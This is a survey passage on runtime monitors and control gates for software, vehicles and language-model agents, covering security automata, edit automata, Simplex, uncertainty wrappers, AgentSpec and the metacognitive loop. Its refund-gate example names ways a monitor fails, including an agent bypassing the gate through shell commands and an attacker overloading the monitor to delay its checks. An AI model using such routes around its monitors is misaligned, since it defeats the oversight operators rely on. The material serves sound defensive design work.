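The best-known problem without a known checker is satisfiability (SAT), which asks whether a logical formula can be made true by assigning true or false to each of its variables. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) describes the existence of a checker for SAT as a long-standing open question. The difficulty is in checking an "unsatisfiable" answer, because the checker has no assignment to test. If the program answers "satisfiable", a checker can set the first variable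 to true and call the program again, switch to false if the answer is now "unsatisfiable", and continue through the remaining variables until it has a full assignment, which it can test directly.

For some problems a checker is unlikely to exist. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* states that any yes-or-no problem with a checker must lie in both NEXP and coNEXP. Roughly, this means that exponentially long proofs must be able to confirm both "yes" and "no" answers. *A Casual Tour Around a Circuit Complexity Bound* (2011) mentions that SUCCINCT 3SAT doesn't seem to have a checker. This is a version of satisfiability in which a small circuit describes an enormous formula. It is among the hardest problems in NEXP, so a checker for it would imply that NEXP and coNEXP are the same class, which most complexity theorists doubt.

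A monitor needs to know less about correct behaviour if it has two programs and a guarantee that one of them is always right, though few operators can offer that guarantee. If the programs agree, their answer is correct, and if they disagree, the monitor only has to determine which one to believe. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* proves that this is possible even for some problems that have no checker unless two complexity classes that appear different are equal.

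A checker can also be limited to part of the task. For example, finding the fastest arrangement of a program can be extremely hard for a compiler, but a checker can ignore speed and test only whether the rearranged program still does the same thing.

All of this assumes that π exists. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a good summary or a suitable study partner, so a monitor for a host that produces these must get its standard of correctness from another source.

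### A model of the host

*A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) studies a host called SAMI, an agent at the Georgia Institute of Technology that suggests study contacts and has served more than 11,000 users of an online master's programme. SAMI uses ChatGPT to extract places, hobbies and academic interests from students' introductions, stores them in a knowledge base, matches students who have something in common and writes them a message. It sometimes makes mistakes, such as recording Atlanta as the home of a student who never mentioned the city.

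The monitor that Kim and colleagues attached to SAMI contains a Task-Method-Knowledge model of the agent. *Tasks* are the agent's goals, *methods* are how it pursues them, and *knowledge* is the information it uses. For example, the entry for the extraction task lists a sentence from a forum post as the input, the extracted items as the output and ChatGPT as the method. It also names the larger module the task belongs to.

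When a student writes "I don't live in New York", the monitor

1. extracts the item that the student wants to change;
2. compares the message with the description of each task, and picks the most similar task or gives up if none is similar enough;
3. retrieves the student's stored data and original post, from which ChatGPT classifies the problem;
4. looks up the task in a library of repair functions and runs the matching one on the stored data;
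5. explains to the student what it changed and why.

The monitor doesn't detect the error in this procedure. The student does, and the model only helps to locate its source. Using the model as a standard would require expectations about what each task should produce, which this type of model can also record. One could be that every extracted place must appear in the post. This would have caught the invented Atlanta, but not another of SAMI's typical errors, in which a student mentions New York as a former home and the agent records it as the current one. (The metacognitive loop relies on expectations that the host's designer declares.)

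Kim and colleagues tested the monitor on 20 cases built from real student data, five for each of four types of problem. For hallucinations, omissions and misinterpretations, they put an error into the knowledge base. In the fourth type, the information was correct but a student wanted to update it. The researchers wrote short feedback messages such as "It's ML for Trading", and gave the monitor a point each for identifying the task and type of problem, correcting the data and explaining the correction.

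| Type of problem | Located, of 5 | Corrected, of 5 | Explained, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Omission | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Misinterpretation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| User's update | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The monitor earned all three points in 15 of the 20 cases. In a preliminary analysis with more detailed messages, it succeeded in all 20, so the brevity of the feedback seems to have caused much of the difficulty.

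The test provides little evidence of the value of the model itself. All four types of problem arise in the extraction task, so the monitor never had to trace an error to any other task. Kim and colleagues also didn't compare their monitor with one that gave ChatGPT the message and the stored data but no model. They planned a trial for spring 2026 in a course with over 500 students.

A model of the host also needs maintenance. The developers revised SAMI's task model over several deployments to keep up with changes in the agent. Otherwise, the monitor would have kept searching for faults using an outdated model.

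### A record of normal runs

A monitor can use the host's past operation as its standard, so nobody has to describe the host. The simplest version is a rule such as "no slower than usual", which OmegaGen's watchdogs use. *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate* (2023) describes a more general method, SafeML, for hosts that contain a machine-learning model. Before deployment, engineers summarize the training data by its cumulative distribution, which gives, for each value of a measurement, the share of examples at or below it. In operation, the monitor collects enough inputs to form a second distribution and measures the distance between the two. If the distance is too large, the monitor can call a human operator.

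Suppose that 10 per cent of the training images for a traffic-sign reader had a brightness below 50, on a scale of 0 to 255, but 60 per cent of the images from the last few minutes do. The two cumulative distributions differ by 0.5 at that brightness, which might mean that it is getting dark and the model is operating outside the conditions it was trained on.

Someone still has to choose how many inputs to collect and what distance is too large. Collecting more inputs delays the warning, but the distance may be mostly due to chance if the sample is small. The original SafeML workflow included no guidance on either choice, although later work proposed a systematic way to estimate both.

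This method doesn't require anyone to know the right answers, so it is easy to apply to a new host. However, it measures unfamiliarity, which doesn't always indicate an error. The sign reader may work well at dusk, in which case the alarm is false, or it may misread a sign in bright sunlight, where the monitor misses the error because every input looks normal. If a program leaked memory in every run that the engineers recorded as healthy, the monitor will also treat leaks as normal for that host.

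### Statistics of past errors

To find out how often the sign reader errs at dusk, somebody has to count its mistakes. Kläs and Sembach (2019) proposed an *uncertainty wrapper* that uses such information. It surrounds an existing model and adds to each output an estimate of the probability that the output is wrong. They illustrate it with traffic-sign recognition and distinguish three sources of uncertainty:

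- *Model fit.* Even on clear images of the kind it was built for, the model makes some mistakes.
- *Data quality.* Rain, darkness or a blurred image makes mistakes more likely.
- *Scope compliance.* The model may be operating outside the conditions for which its builders intended it, for example in a country with different signs.

Counting errors can cover the first two together. Engineers run the model on images with known answers, group the images by conditions such as rain, and count the errors in each group. If the model misread 80 of 1,000 rainy images, the wrapper attaches an uncertainty of 8 per cent to the model's next output in the rain. The observed rate is less reliable for a small group. If the model made no errors in 20 foggy images, the observed rate is zero, but a model with a true error rate of almost 14 per cent would still get all 20 right one time in 20. A wrapper that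 has to be safe should therefore report an upper confidence limit, here about 14 per cent.

Such counts are valid only within the model's scope. A cautious way to include the third source is to treat every output outside the scope as wrong. If *s* is the probability that the current case is within scope and *u* is the error rate there, the output is correct with probability at least *s*(1 − *u*), and the total uncertainty is at most

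1 − *s*(1 − *u*).

For a rainy image with *u* = 0.08 and a 95 per cent chance of being in scope, this gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.92, or 12.6 per cent.

Estimating *s* is harder than estimating *u*, because engineers can't collect examples of every situation they didn't foresee. Later work tries to estimate it from the distances that SafeML measures. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence, uncertainties of Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers gave AlexNet, an image classifier, 1,500 batches of 50 artificially corrupted images, on which its accuracy gradually fell. They then fitted a curve to the measured distances to convert a distance into an uncertainty. Each distance describes a whole batch, so it can't identify a single unfamiliar image among the 50. A curve fitted to artificial blur and noise also may not hold for a sharp image of a foreign road sign.

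Similarly, the counts for the other two sources help only if the wrapper can observe the condition that causes the errors. If the engineers sorted their images by rain and darkness but not by dirt on the lens, the wrapper gives images from a dirty lens on a dry day the same low uncertainty as images from a clean one.

Somebody also has to decide whether an estimate of 12.6 per cent is too much uncertainty, and that depends on the available responses. A low threshold makes sense if the car can slow down until it gets a clearer view of the sign, but if the only response is an emergency stop on a motorway, the same threshold could cause more accidents than it prevents.

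## How the monitor can act on its host

A car's monitor can respond to an unclear traffic sign by slowing the car only if the car provides a way for it to reduce speed. The host therefore limits what a monitor can do as much as what it can observe. The table lists seven common interventions, ordered roughly by how much control over the host they need.

| Intervention | What the monitor does | What the host must offer |
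|---|---|---|
| Record | Logs the verdict or raises an alarm | Nothing beyond the observations |
| Advise | Sends the host a warning or suggestion | An input that the host reads and can act on |
| Ask a person | Holds an action until someone decides | A point where the action can wait, and time to wait |
| Block | Refuses an action | A point that the action must pass before it takes effect, and a host that can carry on after a refusal |
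| Replace | Substitutes another action | The same, plus a substitute that the host can continue from |
| Restart | Stops the host and starts it again | A stop command, a sound state to start from, and time without the host |
| Hand over | Gives control to a fallback | A second controller, and a situation from which it can still recover |

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident that involved both advice and a takeover. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Cockpit warnings sounded "altitude" and then "pull up", and the instructor radioed three times from another aircraft, but the pilot was unconscious and couldn't respond. An automatic system then levelled the wings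 and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A software host may let a monitor do different things at different points. Ferrando's adapters declare which interventions they support at each point. His adapter for the agent framework LangGraph can hold a guarded tool call until the monitors return their results. But a callback that runs after a step has finished can't block that step.

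### Rules that a monitor can enforce by stopping the run

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only terminate its host before a forbidden step. He describes such a monitor as a *security automaton*, a set of states with a transition for every permitted step. Before the host takes a step, the monitor checks for a matching transition from its current state. If it finds one, it follows the transition and lets the host proceed; otherwise it terminates the host.

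His example is a rule that a program must not send messages after it has read a file, which prevents it from leaking the contents. The automaton needs two states:

- It starts in *no file read*, where every step is permitted. Reading a file moves it to *file read*.
- In *file read*, every step except sending a message is permitted, and the state never changes again.

If the program sends a message, reads a file and tries to send another, the monitor ends the run before the second message leaves.

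Schneider proves that a monitor of this type can enforce only *safety properties*, which are properties whose violation occurs at a definite point in a run and which nothing later in the run can repair. Formally, *P* is a safety property if every run that violates *P* has a finite beginning *u* such that every continuation of *u* also violates *P*.

The proof relies on the monitor having no information about how a run would continue. Ending a run rules out every possible continuation, so if any of them would have satisfied the property, the monitor may have stopped an acceptable run. The monitor must also act after a finite number of steps. It can therefore enforce the property only if every violating run has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable.

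Suppose a seller must provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can prevent the seller's program from doing anything else after the payment, but the program may do nothing. It could still provide the service later, so the rule is never definitely broken.

Adding a real-time deadline turns this into a safety property, but the monitor still can't enforce it. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait longer than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can detect a violation but can't prevent one by stopping the program, because the clock keeps running. If the limit is a number of execution steps instead, the monitor can enforce the rule, because stopping the program also stops the count.

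The monitor must be able to terminate the host, every relevant step the host takes must reach the monitor, and the host must not be able to alter the monitor's state. Ensuring that every relevant step reaches the monitor can take a lot of work. To enforce a rule about messages, for example, somebody has to find every way the program can send one, including obscure ones.

Where these requirements hold, some useful rules are easy to enforce. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a monitor exact if it stops every forbidden run in time and never stops a permitted one. They prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which finite traces are forbidden. This is easy to decide for a list of banned actions, because the monitor only has to compare the next action with the list.

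### Holding actions back

Schneider also considered monitors that replace a forbidden action instead of ending the run, and concluded that this made no material difference. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), showed that a monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold actions back and release them later. They model such a monitor as an *edit automaton*, which can suppress actions the host attempts and insert actions on its behalf.

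One of their examples is a rule that any run that does something must eventually perform an audit. If the host tries to delete a file, a monitor that can only stop the run must either permit the deletion, though the audit may never come, or end the run, though the host may have been about to perform the audit. An edit automaton instead suppresses the deletion while the host continues as if it had happened. When the host tries to perform the audit, the monitor inserts the deletion and then the audit. If the audit never comes, the deletion never takes effect. Databases handle transactions similarly, making a group of changes visible only once the whole group is complete.

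Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce nearly every *infinite renewal property*. An infinite run satisfies such a property if and only if infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The audit rule qualifies:

- If the run contains an audit, every beginning that includes it satisfies the rule, and there are infinitely many of these.
- If the run contains no audit, only the empty beginning satisfies the rule.

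The theorem also requires that the empty run be acceptable and that a program can decide whether any given finite run is acceptable. The monitor then holds actions back until the whole run so far is acceptable, and releases them at that point. Every safety property is a renewal property, so edit automata can enforce every property that the simpler monitors can.

They still can't enforce a rule that every opened file must eventually be closed. A program could open file 1, open file 2, close 1, open 3, close 2 and so on forever. It closes every file, but at least one is always open, so the monitor could never release anything.

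Suppression also works only if the host can continue without the real effect. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to send it, because the recipient can't reply before receiving it. A monitor also can't safely delay an action that would have a different effect later, or insert one that needs a secret key it doesn't have. Language-model agents take many actions whose real effect they need before they can continue, since their next step often depends on what a tool returns.

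### Four conditions for prevention

For agents, the usual method is a wrapper that acts as a gate, releasing or refusing each action. Ferrando gives an argument for when such a gate prevents all unsafe effects. Let *u* be the sequence of effects completed so far, *x* the effect of the pending action and *L* the set of safe sequences. The empty sequence is in *L*, and so is every beginning of a safe sequence. The argument has four premises:

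1. Every effect passes through the gate.
2. Checks and effects happen one at a time, so the gate always judges *x* against the actual *u*.
3. The gate refuses every *x* for which *u* followed by *x* is not in *L*.
4. A refusal holds. If the gate refuses an action or fails to answer, the adapter does not release it.

Then the completed effects are always safe, by induction. At the start *u* is empty, which is safe. If the gate refuses an action, *u* stays the same. If it releases one, the new *u* is the old *u* followed by *x*, which is in *L*.

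To see what each premise contributes, imagine an agent that issues refunds and may pay out at most $100 a day in total. If it has paid $60 and requests another $50, the gate refuses, because the total would be $110. Each of the following faults lets too much money out:

- *A route around the gate.* The agent can also run shell commands, and it uses one to call the payment service directly. The gate never receives the request for $50.
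- *Simultaneous checks.* Before the agent has paid anything, two requests for $60 arrive together. The gate checks both against a total of zero and releases both, so the agent pays $120. The gate needs to finish one check and record the payment before it starts the next.
- *A wrong answer.* The adapter passes on the amount but not the currency. The gate counts a refund of 90 pounds as $90 and releases it, although it is worth more than $100.
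- *A refusal that doesn't hold.* The gate refuses the $50, but the adapter only listens to the payment tool and can't stop it. The log contains a refusal, and the customer receives the money anyway.

A monitor that replaces an action must also check the replacement. If it substitutes a $45 refund for the $50 one, the total is still $105. Ferrando points out that the four premises cover only releasing and refusing actions.

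It may take more than one monitor to refuse every unsafe action. Ferrando ran seven scripted sequences on his incident-response agent, containing 34 tool requests, six of them unsafe. One monitor checked that approvals and backups were recent enough and relied on a supplied label to tell whether a report contained secrets. It let through a report to an unapproved destination and a mislabeled report that contained secrets. Another monitor checked only the text and destination of reports, so it missed two repairs that lacked a valid approval. Together they stopped all six unsafe requests and blocked none of the 28 safe ones. He wrote the sequences to fit the rules, so the result shows that the blocking works as designed but gives no error rate for real incidents.

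### Attempts and effects

A refused request is still an attempt, even though its effect never occurs. Ferrando distinguishes attempts from effects because a monitor that confuses them can disable its host.

Suppose the refund monitor checks the property "the agent never requests more than the limit allows". When the agent requests the extra $50, it violates this property permanently, because the request can't be undone. The monitor enters an error state with no exit, like the one in the iterator example. If the gate blocks whenever the verdict is "violated", it will also refuse a later refund of $10, although that would bring the total to only $70. The verdict is correct for the history of requests, but it is the wrong test of whether the next refund is safe.

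The fix is for the gate to check whether the current request would exceed the limit. It adds up the completed payments, refuses the $50 payment because the total would be $110, and permits the $10 payment. A separate monitor can keep a permanent record of the refused payment for whoever reviews the agent's conduct.

Resetting the monitor after each refusal can remove information that the gate needs. Here the monitor would lose its record of the $60 already paid and permit another $100. In Ferrando's system the same mistake could erase an approval or, worse, the withdrawal of one.

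Blocking everything after one attempt sometimes makes sense. For example, an operator may want the whole task to end if an agent tries to copy passwords to an outside address. Ferrando suggests that a monitor that never lifts its block should cover only a single task that the operators intend to abort, so that it doesn't disable the agent's other work.

### Handing over while recovery is still possible

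Blocking an action is enough for a refund, because the money stays where it is. A moving vehicle or aircraft keeps moving even if the monitor blocks the next command, so something else has to take control.

The Simplex architecture, which computer scientist Lui Sha described in a 2001 article, has three parts: an unverified controller that performs well, a simple fallback that engineers have verified, and a rule for switching between them. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any. A quick pass through the result then checks that it is in order. If the result is out of order or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the output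 is correct whatever faults the fast program has.

A command to a vehicle or aircraft often has no such check, because nobody can say whether it is the correct one. Simplex instead tests the state the command would lead to. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it breaks no safety limit, and *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the system within safe limits from then on. The switching rule has to keep the system recoverable, which is stricter than keeping it admissible. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can stop in time.

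A slower example shows when the switch has to come. A car drives towards a wall at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with 60 metres to go. The fallback brakes at *b* = 5 m/s², so from speed *v* it needs *v*²/2*b* metres to stop, which is 40 metres at the start. The monitor checks every *T* = 0.5 seconds. Between checks, the unverified controller might accelerate at up to *a* = 2 m/s². The monitor may therefore leave it in charge only if the distance to the wall is at least

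*vT* + *aT*²/2 + (*v* + *aT*)²/2*b*.

The first two terms are the distance that the car covers before the next check, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. Suppose the controller does accelerate as hard as it can:

| Time | Speed | Distance to wall | Needed to stop now | Needed if the switch waits for the next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 m/s | 60.0 m | 40.0 m | 54.4 m |
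| 0.5 s | 21 m/s | 49.8 m | 44.1 m | 59.2 m |
| 1.0 s | 22 m/s | 39.0 m | 48.4 m | 64.2 m |

At the start, 60 metres is more than 54.4, so the controller may continue. At 0.5 seconds, 49.8 metres is less than 59.2, so the monitor switches. The car stops less than six metres from the wall.

A simpler rule would switch when the wall is closer than the current stopping distance. At 0.5 seconds the wall is 49.8 metres away and the stopping distance is 44.1 metres, so the rule leaves the controller in charge. Half a second later the wall is 39 metres away and the stopping distance is 48.4 metres. The brakes come on, but the car hits the wall at almost 10 metres per second, or 35 km/h. A monitor that waited for a violation of "do not hit the wall" would not have braked.

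The calculation also depends on how quickly the car can slow down. If the road is wet and the car slows at only 3.5 m/s², it needs 63 metres to stop from 21 metres per second, so the switch at 0.5 seconds comes too late. A monitor that used 3.5 m/s² in its calculation would have switched at the start, when the car could still stop within 57.1 metres.

The formula includes nothing about how the unverified controller works except the limit on acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues consider this a major advantage because engineers can change or replace that controller without verifying the monitor again. But the fallback and the set of recoverable states are specific to one type of vehicle, so a new host needs new ones.

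Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight software is new and complex, while its fallback, a secondary controller, uses control laws from the Boeing 747 with over 25 years of service. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the older control laws can keep it stable.

The monitor also needs a rule for giving control back. Switching too often can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore requires the fallback to stay in control for a minimum time while the system settles.

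According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the unverified controller. If the computer that runs both controllers freezes, a restart may be the only possible intervention. But a car at 20 metres per second covers 40 metres during a two-second restart, so the switching rule would also have to allow for that distance.

### When the monitor gives no answer

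A monitor can crash, lose its connection or take too long. The system then *fails open* if the monitor's adapter releases the pending action, or *fails closed* if the adapter refuses it. Ferrando's prevention argument requires failing closed, because a single unchecked action invalidates it.

Failing closed can interrupt many tasks. Suppose a monitor misses its deadline in one check out of 1,000, independently each time, and an agent makes 200 tool calls per task. The chance of at least one needless refusal during a task is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 per cent. If the system fails open, missed deadlines cause no refusals, and an unsafe action has only a 0.1 per cent chance of escaping the check. But this figure holds only if delays are unrelated to whether an action is unsafe. If an attacker can slow the monitor, for example by giving it an enormous document to examine, the unsafe actions may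 be the ones it fails to check.

Whether a gate should fail closed, blocking the action when the monitor fails, depends on what happens if the action doesn't take place. A payment can usually wait, so a gate on payments should normally fail closed, but a gate on a car's brake commands should not, because failing to brake is itself dangerous. A physical host may need a prepared response that is safer than either releasing or blocking the command.

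*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) drops the requirement to verify the fallback controller in advance and instead checks the controllers' commands at run time. If the check runs out of time, such designs use a stored safe sequence of commands, according to *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

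A late answer can still be useful for an alarm or a later correction, but it can't prevent an action the adapter has already released. Ferrando's system ignores answers that arrive after it has made a decision. It also marks a monitor as out of step if some events didn't reach it, since a prompt answer based on an incomplete history may be worse than no answer.

### AgentSpec, a rule language for agents

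*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language in which users write rules for agents that run on language models. Each rule names a triggering event, conditions to check and an intervention. For example, a rule can require the agent to ask the user when a bank transfer is going to someone who is not a verified family member. The other possible interventions are to stop the task, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model re-examine its plan. The last is a form of advice, which may or may not improve the host's performance.

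The adapter for LangChain, a widely used framework for agents, intercepts the function that runs the agent's next step. It can check rules before an action, after its result arrives, and when the agent finishes. For a new kind of task, somebody has to write the rules' conditions as short programs, such as one that tests whether a command deletes files.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of host. One was an agent that writes and runs code, which they gave 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent refused many of them and tried to run code 422 times. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79 per cent. In two of the categories, the agent had not written the faulty code that the instructions asked for. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 91 per cent. Most of the remaining misses were programs that leak secrets through side effects such as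 timing. The rules flagged 3 of 25 in that category.

In the experiment, the researchers inspected the flagged programs themselves. They judged 58 of the 333 harmless and let them run. An operator who uses these rules would therefore have to inspect some harmless code, and the protection depends on how carefully they inspect what is flagged.

The second host was an agent that controls a robotic arm in household tasks. Without rules, it completed up to 79 per cent of the hazardous tasks, depending on the type of hazard, but it completed none with 12 rules in place. One rule, which stops the arm from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of suitable objects, covered 96 of the 250 hazardous cases. The rules also reduced the share of safe tasks that the agent completed from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. The third host, driving software, obeyed traffic law in all eight scenarios that had previously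 led to violations. Checking a rule took less than three milliseconds on average, compared with about 10 to 25 seconds for an agent's whole run.

These results apply to risks already described. Wang and colleagues wrote the coding agent's rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, and a new type of risk would need a new rule.

They also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules. Its rules caught 87 per cent of the risky code in cases it had not seen, and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For the robotic arm, about 96 per cent of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29 per cent of the hazards. Some of the rules were too crude. One banned all pouring, even onto a houseplant. Another brought the car to a sudden stop whenever an obstacle came within five metres. This prevented the collisions in the test, but a car with the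 brakes from the example above can stop within five metres only if it is travelling at about 25 km/h or less.

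## The metacognitive loop, a general-purpose monitor

AgentSpec's rules cover only dangers someone has already described. The Maryland group and its collaborators wanted a monitor that would also help with failures nobody had foreseen. Their metacognitive loop is probably the most explicit attempt to build a monitor that can be added to any host.

Schmill and colleagues hypothesize that the many possible perturbations make systems fail in only a limited number of ways, and that even fewer remedies are useful. Haidarian and colleagues give nine examples of remedies that they think apply to almost any anomaly: give up, ask for help, try again, ignore the problem, make small random changes, confirm the data, check the equipment, shut down, or start training.

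### Two kinds of generality

According to Schmill and colleagues, a host-general module would work "out-of-the-box" once the host had provided at least its expectations, the readings needed to check them, and a list of any actions the module may adjust. An anomaly-general module would have a set of anomaly types broad enough to cover virtually every specific anomaly.

The two goals aren't fully independent, because anomalies tend to be specific to a host or domain. A module could easily achieve anomaly generality with a single type, "something is wrong", and a single remedy, "ask for help", but it would be useless. Useful types have to be broad enough to cover many hosts but narrow enough to lead to different remedies.

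### From a missing reward to a repair

The module works in three phases. It *notes* that the host has violated an expectation, *assesses* the probable cause, and *guides* the host towards a response. It then monitors whether the response worked.

Schmill and colleagues illustrate this with a reinforcement learner, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. It moves around a grid of squares and keeps a table of Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each action in each square will bring. The learning rate α sets how much each new experience changes the table. The exploration rate ε is the share of moves that the program picks at random.

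Suppose the program steps left into a square that has always held a reward, but somebody has moved the reward. The module traces the problem through three linked networks that its designers call ontologies.

1. *Indications.* The program had three expectations for this move: a reward of a certain size, a horizontal position one lower than before, and an unchanged vertical position. Both positions are as expected, but no reward arrives. The module makes a fresh copy of its networks and enters the violation as evidence. This raises its belief in two general nodes, "reward" (the type of reading) and "unchanged" (the reading should have changed but didn't). Together they raise its belief in the event "reward not received".
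2. *Failures.* That event has links to "sensor failure" and "model error". Each has more specific versions. A sensor may report nothing or report wrong values, and one kind of model error is that the program's predictions no longer fit the world. For this host, that would mean that the Q-table is out of date.
3. *Responses.* Model errors have links to general remedies such as "modify predictive models". These lead to actions that this particular host can carry out: raise α, raise ε, or clear the Q-table and start again.

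The reasoning starts with the host program's readings, passes through general nodes that come with the module, and ends with the host's settings. The host supplies the expectations at the start and the concrete actions at the end. The host's designer also declares properties such as "employs reinforcement learning", which gives "clear the Q-table" a nonzero probability of being a useful response.

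In *Self-adjusting autonomous systems*, Cox and Perlis describe the three networks as one Bayesian network of true-or-false variables. An indication is true if the module has observed it. The module can't observe failures directly, so it computes their probabilities from the indications. A response is true if it would probably repair the failure.

### Why there is a network of failures

Early versions of the loop went straight from indications to responses. Schmill, Josyula and colleagues explain in *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems* that they added the middle network because indications are ambiguous. One indication can suggest several failures, and sometimes only a combination of indications suggests a particular failure.

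Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1 per cent chance that the reward sensor has failed and a 4 per cent chance that somebody has moved the reward, and that nothing else can explain a missing reward. When the reward doesn't arrive, the probabilities become 20 per cent for a failed sensor and 80 per cent for a moved reward (ignoring the small chance of both), so clearing the Q-table seems sensible. But suppose the module also detects that the sensor has sent no readings at all for a while, which always happens with a failed sensor and one time in 100 with a working one. The probability of a failed sensor rises to 96 per cent. The right response is now to reset the sensor, because clearing the table would throw away good knowledge.

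The middle network also helps after a repair has failed. In another of their examples, a user tells a train-control program, "Send the Boston train to New York," when there are two trains in Boston. The program sends the wrong one. The user says "No" and repeats the command.

The "No" leaves the program with two contradictory records of what the user wants. The module first attributes the contradiction to a wrong model of the user's intentions, so the program drops the older intention and asks for a new command. When the user repeats the command, the contradiction returns. The module then lowers the probability it assigns to the first explanation, which raises the probability of an error in how the program carries out commands. To fix that error, the program revisits earlier assumptions, including the assumption that either train would do, and sends the other train.

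### Ranking the responses

Several responses usually remain possible, and Schmill and colleagues rank them by

expected cost = cost × (1 − belief that the response will work).

The host declares the cost. The module tries the responses "in reverse order" of expected cost, presumably lowest first. The numbers below are invented, and the last column assumes that a failure changes only the belief in the response that failed.

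| Response | Cost | Belief that it will work | Expected cost | Expected cost after raising α has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise α | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Raise ε | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Clear the Q-table | 10 | 0.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The module first recommends raising α. If this doesn't help, the module lowers its belief in that response. Even if the belief falls to zero, the expected cost rises only to 1.0, which is still the lowest in the table. With the formula alone, the module would therefore keep recommending raising α forever. A response's expected cost can't exceed its actual cost, however often the response fails, so a low-cost response can stay first indefinitely.

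The designs in these papers prevent this with a separate step. After a failure, the module of Schmill and colleagues moves to the "next most highly rated response", which implies that it skips the one that failed. In *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition*, Anderson, Schmill and colleagues deactivate the failed response.

The exception would be unnecessary if the module divided each response's cost by its belief in that response. Suppose responses A and B have costs *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> and independent chances *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> of working. Trying A first and B only if A fails costs *c*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>A</sub>)*c*<sub>B</sub> on average. The opposite order costs *c*<sub>B</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>B</sub>)*c*<sub>A</sub>. The first sum is smaller exactly when *c*<sub>A</sub>/*p*<sub>A</sub> is less than *c*<sub>B</sub>/*p*<sub>B</sub>, so the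 module should rank responses by this ratio, lowest first. The ratios for the three responses in the table are 2, 6 and 12.5, which keeps them in the same order. But as the belief in a failed response approaches zero, its ratio grows without limit and the response drops to the bottom.

Under either formula, the module has to decide when a response has failed. Schmill and colleagues describe this decision as "quite complex" and leave it unresolved. A response may take time, depend on answers from a user, or work only some of the time. If the module gives up on a higher learning rate after ten moves, it may discard a response that would have worked after a thousand.

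### Connecting the module to a host

McNany, Josyula and colleagues describe the interface of the general-purpose module, GP-MCL, in *Metacognitive Guidance in a Dialog Agent*. GP-MCL runs as a separate server, and the host communicates with it through a TCP/IP socket, the kind of connection programs use over the internet.

The host first declares its sensors, its expectations, and the corrections it can carry out. A rover's adapter might declare a position sensor, the expectation that the position changes while the motor runs, and the corrections "back up" (cost 2) and "recalibrate" (cost 5). The host then sends the current values at regular intervals. If a value violates an expectation, the module returns a suggestion, which the host may follow or ignore. Finally, the host reports whether it followed the suggestion and whether the action succeeded.

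The module records sensor states, types of violation, and successful and failed repairs. It uses this record to update its probabilities, so it learns which responses suit which violations and doesn't keep suggesting one that fails.

This design requires little from the host, but the module can only advise and can't block an action or restart the host. It receives only the values that the host's designer chose to declare. McNany and colleagues describe it as responding to updates, so a host that froze and sent none might never receive a suggestion. The module also learns from the host's reports of success. If a rover with a faulty position sensor reports that backing up worked when it did nothing, the module will raise its estimate of how well backing up works.

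### Trials with built-in loops

The group has applied the metacognitive loop to many hosts, but these trials didn't all use the same module. Schmill, Josyula and colleagues point out that in the early studies they developed the loop together with its host, with no sharp boundary between the two. Those loops used detailed knowledge of how the host worked. So the trials are evidence that self-monitoring can help, but not that one module can serve many hosts.

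| Host | Type of loop | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Built in | Scores for 22 changes of reward |
| Train dialogue | Built in | Examples of repaired misunderstandings |
| Neural network for navigation | Built in | Better behaviour in training and faster learning |
| Tank game | Built in, later with the three networks | A repaired plan |
| Robots, rovers, air traffic simulation, dialogue | General module | Successful connection |

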